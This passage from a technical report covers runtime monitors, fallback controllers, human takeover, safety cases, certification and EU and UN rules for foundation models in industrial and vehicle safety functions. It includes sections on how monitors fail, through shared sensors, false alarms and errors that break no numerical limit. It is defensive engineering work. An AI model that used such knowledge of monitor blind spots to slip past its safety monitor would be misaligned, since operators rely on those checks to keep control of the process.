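Simplex requires a fallback controller that works from whatever state the model has left the process in. This is easy when the fallback only has to close a valve, but an aircraft cannot stop in midair. Hobbs and colleagues suggest that an aircraft's fallback could fly circles in clear airspace. A humanoid robot carrying a load might have to put it down and crouch before switching off its motors.

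The longer the fallback takes to work, the earlier the monitor has to switch. If cooling took 60 seconds instead of 20 to stop the temperature rise, the reactor's switching point would fall from 106 to 86 °C, well below its normal temperature, and the model would never be in control. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) suggests that a monitor can allow the model only as much freedom as engineers can show the fallback can handle, even if the fallback could handle more.

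### Shared sensors and computers

If the model and the monitor use the same temperature probe, one fault can mislead both. Suppose the probe reads 10 degrees too low. The monitor then switches at a true temperature of 116 °C, and the reactor reaches 128 °C before the cooling takes effect. The monitor works as designed, but the engineers allowed for a probe error of only 2 degrees.

A second probe of the same type helps against random faults, but both may drift in the same way. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) therefore recommends using different algorithms or kinds of sensor. For the reactor, a pressure sensor could reveal a temperature rise that both probes miss.

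The complex software, monitor and fallback can also fail together if they share a computer. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the protection fails if an operating system fault crashes the monitor or the fallback. Sha therefore requires that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt or delay the simple part. The safest arrangement is to run the monitor and fallback on their own hardware, with a valve that moves to its safe position if their signal stops.

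### The cost of unnecessary switching

A cautious monitor can interrupt work that would have gone well. Fraunhofer IKS's *Sicherheitsarchitektur für KI-Komponenten in der Produktion* (2026) describes tests the German research institute ran for Hitachi, in which a simulated robot arm moved a workpiece while a person entered its workspace in various ways. The arm's controller had learned by trial and error and was not a foundation model. Across 10,000 scenarios, each added safeguard made the system safer, and all of them together worked best. But the safeguards sometimes intervened when the controller would have finished safely on its own. Fraunhofer IKS considers the lost productivity acceptable.

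The production lost to false alarms depends on how often the monitor checks for errors and how long each interruption lasts. A threshold with a false-alarm rate of 1% per check, checked once a minute, gives about 14 false alarms a day. If each one interrupted production for half an hour, the reactor would lose about seven hours a day. Engineers can require several exceedances in a row before switching, but they then have to include the extra delay when they calculate the switching point.

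### Errors that break no numerical limit

A barrier function for collisions would not stop a robot from delivering the wrong chemical to a reactor, because the robot may move slowly, avoid every obstacle and keep all its motors within their limits while doing so. Such errors are common. In the simulated tasks used by Podolinsky and colleagues, 37% of GR00T's failures involved the wrong object and another 12% the wrong destination.

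Both failures that Yang and Wang's monitor missed were of this kind. The detector had labelled a pedestrian with high confidence as something else, such as a statue, and no rule covered that. Yang and Wang propose a new rule against labelling pedestrians as statues, but the monitor could apply it only if it had information from another source that the object was a person.

Rules can catch some of these errors if they refer to the task. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) checks whether a command still lets a vehicle pass its required checkpoints and avoid restricted areas. In the factory, a conventional program could compare the barcode on the container with the order before the robot empties it. But engineers have to foresee each error, and they can't list them all for a robot that accepts any instruction.

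### The human operator as fallback

Companies often rely on a person to notice the remaining errors and take over, but people need time. If an operator needs 60 seconds to read an alarm, understand it and open the reactor's cooling valve, the alarm has to sound at

120 − 0.5 × (4 + 60 + 20) − 2 = 76 °C

This is 22 degrees below the normal operating temperature, so the operator cannot be the fallback for this hazard.

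A person may also be unable to respond at all. Hobbs and colleagues describe how a student pilot lost consciousness in an F-16 in May 2016. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Cockpit warnings and three radio calls from his instructor had no effect. An automatic system then levelled the wings and pulled the aircraft up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

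That system succeeded partly because its developers took false alarms seriously. One pilot indicated that a single unnecessary recovery would probably make pilots switch the system off. The developers therefore ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. In a 1995 study, they had pilots dive towards the ground and start a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. The developers concluded that pilots would accept an automatic recovery if it began no more than 1.5 seconds before it would be too late to avoid the ground.

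Plant operators face many more alarms than that. If ten models each exceeded their alarm threshold 14 times a day by chance, they would produce a false alarm about every ten minutes. An operator who took five minutes to check each one would spend half the shift doing so. Waymo's remote workers had the same difficulty during the San Francisco power cut.

CISA and its partners also list operators' loss of skill as a risk. This is harder to measure, and probably no plant has yet run under a foundation model for long enough to measure it. But operators can get little practice at taking over. If a model hands over control once a month and 20 operators share the shifts, each takes over about once every 20 months, probably in a situation the model could not handle. Operators can keep in practice by running the process manually on a fixed schedule and rehearsing takeovers in a simulator, including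 some with a faulty probe.

People are better suited to decisions that can wait. In the reactor, the fallback should take over automatically at 106 °C and stay in control. An operator can then find out whether the model, the probe or the cooling was at fault, and decide whether to return control to the model.

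## Certifying the system and keeping the approval valid after changes

A company that has tested its model and installed a fallback usually still has to convince an outside party, such as a regulator, insurer or certification company, that the whole system is safe. The approval covers only the version that party assessed, in the conditions it considered.

### What a certifier asks for

A certifier traces each requirement through the design to the tests. For the reactor's conventional trip, the certifier can trace the requirement to act within 60 seconds to a few lines of code, and then to the tests of those lines. With a foundation model, engineers can link a requirement such as "warn of a cooling loss" to a set of tests, but not to the particular parameters, among billions, that produce the warning.

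Certifiers also examine the development process, including who may change the system, who reviews the changes and whether the tested version is the one in use. A plant operator can document this for its own software, prompts and sensor connections, but depends on the supplier's records for the model.

Developers bring the results together in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. They divide a main claim into smaller ones until they can support each with a test, a calculation or a document. Chen and colleagues use a newer form called Assurance 2.0, which adds "defeaters", or reasons why a claim might be false. Developers must refute each defeater or openly accept it as a remaining risk. Chen and colleagues also warn that the usual diagrams show how the claims fit together but give little help in judging the evidence. Companies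 sometimes draw these diagrams only to document decisions they have already made.

### A safety case for the reactor's adviser

Suppose a language model explains alarms to a reactor's operators and recommends actions, but cannot send commands. The reactor's relief valve and SIL 3 trip together allow for one cooling loss a year. The main claim is that, with the model in use, the reactor stays within its limit of 5 uncontrolled runaways per million years.

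| Claim | Possible evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The adviser cannot affect the trip or the relief valve | Wiring and network drawings, tests with the adviser sending false data | Supported |
| Bad advice does not raise cooling losses above one a year | Fixed limits on what operators can change, simulator sessions with wrong advice | Partly supported |
| The advice is correct in the stated operating conditions | Tests with the plant's own cases, including faulty sensors | Supported only for conditions like those tested |
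| The training data were suitable and did not contain the test cases | The supplier's description | Unsupported: the operator cannot inspect the data |
| The supplier developed the model under a controlled process | The supplier's records, if it shares them | Usually unsupported |
| The model in use is the one the company tested | A checksum for a downloaded model, a contract for a cloud model | Supported for a download, weaker for a cloud model |

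The main claim depends on the trip being independent and on cooling being lost no more than once a year. If the model performed the trip itself, the unsupported claims would make the argument fail. Here they mainly affect how useful the advice is, although the company needs a separate argument for other hazards, such as advice to open a vessel that is still under pressure.

One defeater is that an operator might bypass the trip because the adviser has called an alarm false. Wiring drawings do not rule this out, because the adviser affects the trip through the operator. The company could fit the bypass with a lock and give the key to a supervisor who does not use the adviser.

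Missing evidence about the training data is harder to supply. AMLAS, a method for building safety cases for machine learning, calls for evidence from every stage between data collection and deployment, but a plant that buys a finished model has no access to the first stages. The plant can at least test the model on recordings made after the supplier finished training it, since the model cannot have memorised the answers for those.

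### Standards for AI in safety functions

Road vehicles have the most developed guidance. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, covers safety requirements, data, system design, testing and the evidence for a safety argument. It supplements ISO 26262, the car industry's version of IEC 61508. According to Embedded Computing Design's *ISO 8800 Is Coming to Your Next Platform Program* (2026), ISO 26262 assumes that software gives the same output for the same input. ISO/PAS 8800 therefore adds stated operating conditions that the system enforces while driving, records of where the training data came from, and evidence of safe behaviour across representative real conditions.

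A PAS is a preliminary standard. On October 7, 2026, ISO registered a project for the general requirements of a full international standard, ISO 8800. These requirements are meant to apply to any AI technology, and details for machine learning are planned for later parts.

Outside road vehicles, the main project is the ISO/IEC 22440 series. BSI, the British standards body, published a proposal for the series which explains that existing functional safety standards do not fully cover AI and that this makes it hard for industries to adopt. The first part will contain requirements, the second guidance and the third examples. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* lists three uses that the requirements will cover:

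- AI inside a safety function
- a conventional safety function that protects people from an AI system
- AI as a tool for developing safety functions.

The reactor's adviser and trip fit the second description, which may therefore become the most useful one for companies with large models.

None of this is ready to certify against. The comment period on the committee draft of the third part closed on April 11, 2026, according to the ISO/IEC project record, and in October the certification company TÜV SÜD still described the series as under development. Until the series is published, certifiers have to work from IEC 61508 and the classification in ISO/IEC TR 5469.

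### Statistical testing by an outside company

TÜV SÜD announced in October 2026 that it would assess products using test results from QuantPi, a German company that measures how AI systems behave. QuantPi gives each result with a confidence limit, such as "with 95% confidence, the failure rate is below 1%". Its method works with any kind of model and needs no access to the parameters or training data. The first area is "physical AI", which includes humanoid robots and other autonomous machines.

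This approach suits plant operators who cannot inspect their supplier's model, because it measures behaviour. But supporting a claim about rare failures still requires just as many failure-free tests, and someone has to decide which tests are representative. TÜV SÜD acknowledges that modelling and testing a robot's whole environment is difficult.

The description comes from the two companies selling the service. Their announcement contains no test results and names no certified product. QuantPi's chief executive refers to "formal recognition" of its evidence by a notified body, an organisation authorised by an EU country to assess products. That recognition applies to a testing method, and a foundation model would still have to pass the tests.

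### How the EU's AI Act treats safety components

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These duties include data governance, logging, cybersecurity and monitoring after sale. A system can be high-risk if it is a safety component in a regulated product, such as a lift, or in critical infrastructure.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the definition of a safety component in July 2026. A component now qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. According to the law's introduction, user assistance, performance optimisation and automation are not safety functions in themselves.

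The second half of the definition, which covers failure, still matters for such systems. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) gives the example of software that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently. The draft guidelines treat this software as a safety component because its failure could produce carbon monoxide or cause an explosion. The guidelines predate the final law, but the law kept the wording about failure.

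The draft is narrower for critical infrastructure. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) explains that, to be high-risk in this category, a system must directly protect digital infrastructure, road traffic or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A national authority must also have designated the operator as a critical entity, so the same model can be high-risk at one company and not at another. Chemical reactors are not on the list, so an AI adviser for one could be high-risk only under the rules for products.

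| System | High-risk in the draft? |
|---|---|
| Pressure sensor for drinking water that uses AI | Yes |
| Adjusting traffic lights to the traffic | Yes |
| Detecting anomalies in grid data to monitor critical functions, such as shutdown procedures | Yes |
| Detecting anomalies in grid data for an operator to check | No |
| Forecasting electricity demand, with separate safety functions | No |
| Predicting maintenance needs of gas pipelines, with independent safety systems | No |

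The two anomaly detectors could be the same model, and a supplier might place it in either row by describing its purpose differently. Most current uses of time-series foundation models are closer to the last three rows. The European Commission also excludes a system that forecasts grid imbalances every 15 minutes, because the link to any harm is indirect, though it accepts that errors could affect grid stability. TR 5469 would probably put such a system at usage level C, where extra requirements apply. A company that follows only the AI Act may therefore skip work that safety engineers would consider necessary.

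### New dates and the removal of machinery

The Digital Omnibus also postponed the high-risk duties, because the standards and national authorities that companies need were late.

| Use of AI | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Safety component in critical infrastructure | December 2, 2027 |
| Safety component of a regulated product | August 2, 2028 |
| High-risk AI in machinery, under the Machinery Regulation | August 2, 2028 at the latest |

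Machinery, which includes most factory robots, has its own row because the Omnibus removed it from the AI Act's direct high-risk rules. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation through a delegated act, a legal text it adopts under powers given by the legislators. The European Union's legislators justify the change by saying that the two laws could overlap and that the specific nature of machinery calls for simpler rules within the sector. They require a level of protection consistent with the AI Act.

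Representatives of the European Trade Union Confederation object to the change, arguing in Social Europe in August 2026 that it leaves machinery without equivalent AI rules until the Commission acts. Manufacturers may use the AI Act's standards in the meantime, but the unions point out that a standard cannot create a protection that the law does not contain. They give the example of a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a worker and does not brake, leaving no record of why. They fear that any further narrowing of the definition of "safety component" could exclude such brakes.

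The unions are right that nobody yet knows what the delegated act will contain. But the gap is smaller than they suggest, because the AI Act's duties for other products also start only in August 2028. Machinery will fall behind if the Commission misses its deadline. The forklift's brake still meets the new definition because its purpose is to prevent injuries.

From January 20, 2027, the Machinery Regulation will also require a notified body to assess safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning, and the machine must stay within defined limits however that behaviour develops. Gowling WLG's *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026) interprets this as covering all machinery that uses machine learning for safety functions. The regulation's wording is less clear about a model that stops learning before it goes into use, which is how most companies would want to run a foundation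 model in a safety function.

### The UN's rules for driverless vehicles

The United Nations' vehicle-regulation forum took a different approach on June 24, 2026, when it adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Manufacturers must show in a safety case that their system poses no unreasonable risk, then monitor and report on it in service. Auditors must examine how the manufacturer manages safety over the system's whole life, and simulators and other test environments must meet strict credibility criteria (UN News, 2026).

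The regulation governs vehicle approval in the countries that apply it. A parallel text, the Global Technical Regulation, takes effect only through each country's own rulemaking. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft Global Technical Regulation relies on safety assurance rather than explicit performance figures.

Safety cases let regulators assess systems for which nobody has devised sufficient tests, but regulators then have to find what the manufacturer left out. For example, a safety case for Waymo's taxis that considered one car at a time could have looked complete before the San Francisco power cut.

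### What a change can invalidate

An approval rests on evidence about one model, one set of sensors and one range of conditions. Any of these can change while the rest of the system stays the same.

| Change | Evidence at risk | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier updates the model | All tests of the model's outputs | GPT-6.2 Astra guesses more often than GPT-6 Astra when it does not know an answer |
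| The company fine-tunes the model | Fault tests, even if accuracy improves | Retraining one forecaster with a different random seed more than doubled the effect of its worst sensor fault |
| Technicians replace a sensor | Tests of sensor reading and timing | If a new probe reports every 5 seconds instead of every second, a patch of 32 readings takes 160 seconds to fill |
| The plant drifts slowly | Results from the old operating conditions | A cooling pipe clogs over several months |

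Slow drift is especially difficult to handle, because there is no particular day on which someone could decide to repeat the tests.

Under the Digital Omnibus, a high-risk system that was lawfully on the market before the new duties begin can stay there without meeting them. If its design changes significantly after that date, it must meet all of them, including a conformity assessment. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, whether or not they change. The rule spares companies from recertifying old equipment, but it also gives them a reason to postpone an update that would fix a known fault.

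### A procedure for changes

A plant can manage most changes with five steps.

1. **Freeze the version.** The company records the model's checksum, its settings and prompts, the software that prepares the data, the hardware and the list of sensors. For a cloud model, the contract should guarantee access to a fixed version and notice before the supplier withdraws it.
2. **Define the triggers.** Engineers decide in advance which events require new tests. Any change to the frozen items is one. Others might be cooling water outside the tested temperatures, or twice the usual number of false alarms in a month.
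3. **Rerun the tests.** A new model needs all of them, including the sensor-fault and timing tests, while a new probe of the same type may need only calibration and a short check. The set should include every failure seen in operation, and some cases that nobody has used to choose between versions.
4. **Run both versions in parallel.** The new version receives live data, but operators see only the old version's advice. Engineers then examine the cases where the two disagree.
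5. **Keep a way back.** The old version stays installed, and staff practise returning to it.

Parallel running is good at revealing everyday problems such as extra false alarms, but it reveals little about emergencies because a real cooling loss is unlikely during a trial of a few months. Cooling losses therefore have to be simulated. For a controller, parallel running also shows only what the new version would have proposed, since its commands never reach the plant and cannot affect the next reading.

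Going back to the old model does not always restore the approval. If technicians have replaced the temperature probe with a different type, neither model has been tested with the new probe. The company then has to refit the old type of probe or run the reactor without the adviser until the tests are complete, so operators need to be able to work without it.

### Proposals for continuous certification

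Some developers want to replace occasional reapproval with constant measurement. Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC-2*, a draft from the company Wybe Labs, define compliance as a distance:

Δ(t) = d(S(t), B)

B is the certified region, the set of states and conditions that the approval covers, and S(t) is the system's state at time t. The distance is zero inside the region and grows as the system moves away from it. The measurements cover the model, its capabilities, its performance in operation and its environment.

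The response depends on what has changed. If a robot's behaviour has moved too far from the certified region, it loses some of its permissions or has to pass new tests. If the environment has changed, Eide and Holt call for a new certification or revised operating conditions, because the old approval no longer covers the environment where the robot works. Suppose the reactor's approval covers cooling water between 5 and 20 °C, and a hot summer warms it to 24 °C. The company has no evidence about how well the adviser works at that temperature, even though the adviser itself has not become worse.

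A collision or excessive force triggers an immediate safe stop, whatever the other measurements show. For other events, the scheme judges a system by its worst confirmed result instead of its average. A bad reading counts only after a second reading or a check of the measurement confirms it, because a faulty sensor could otherwise restrict a robot permanently. Every confirmed failure that leads to recertification becomes a compulsory test.

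The proposal deals with slow drift better than a procedure that waits for someone to report a change. Its weakness is that nobody can measure the distance as a single number, as Eide and Holt acknowledge, so engineers have to infer it from indirect signs such as error counts and sensor statistics. The size of a change in these signs may be a poor guide to the loss of accuracy, as in the study of supply-chain predictions during the pandemic. Signs from normal operation are also a poor guide to how an adviser would respond to its first real cooling loss.

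Continuous measurement therefore seems more useful for triggering new tests than for replacing them. Both approaches can also use an idea that Eide and Holt take from the US Food and Drug Administration's change plans. A company and its certifier agree in advance which changes are acceptable and how to check each one. For the reactor, such a plan could let technicians install an identical probe after calibration, require the full set of tests for any new version of the adviser, and rule out any change that connects the adviser to the trip.
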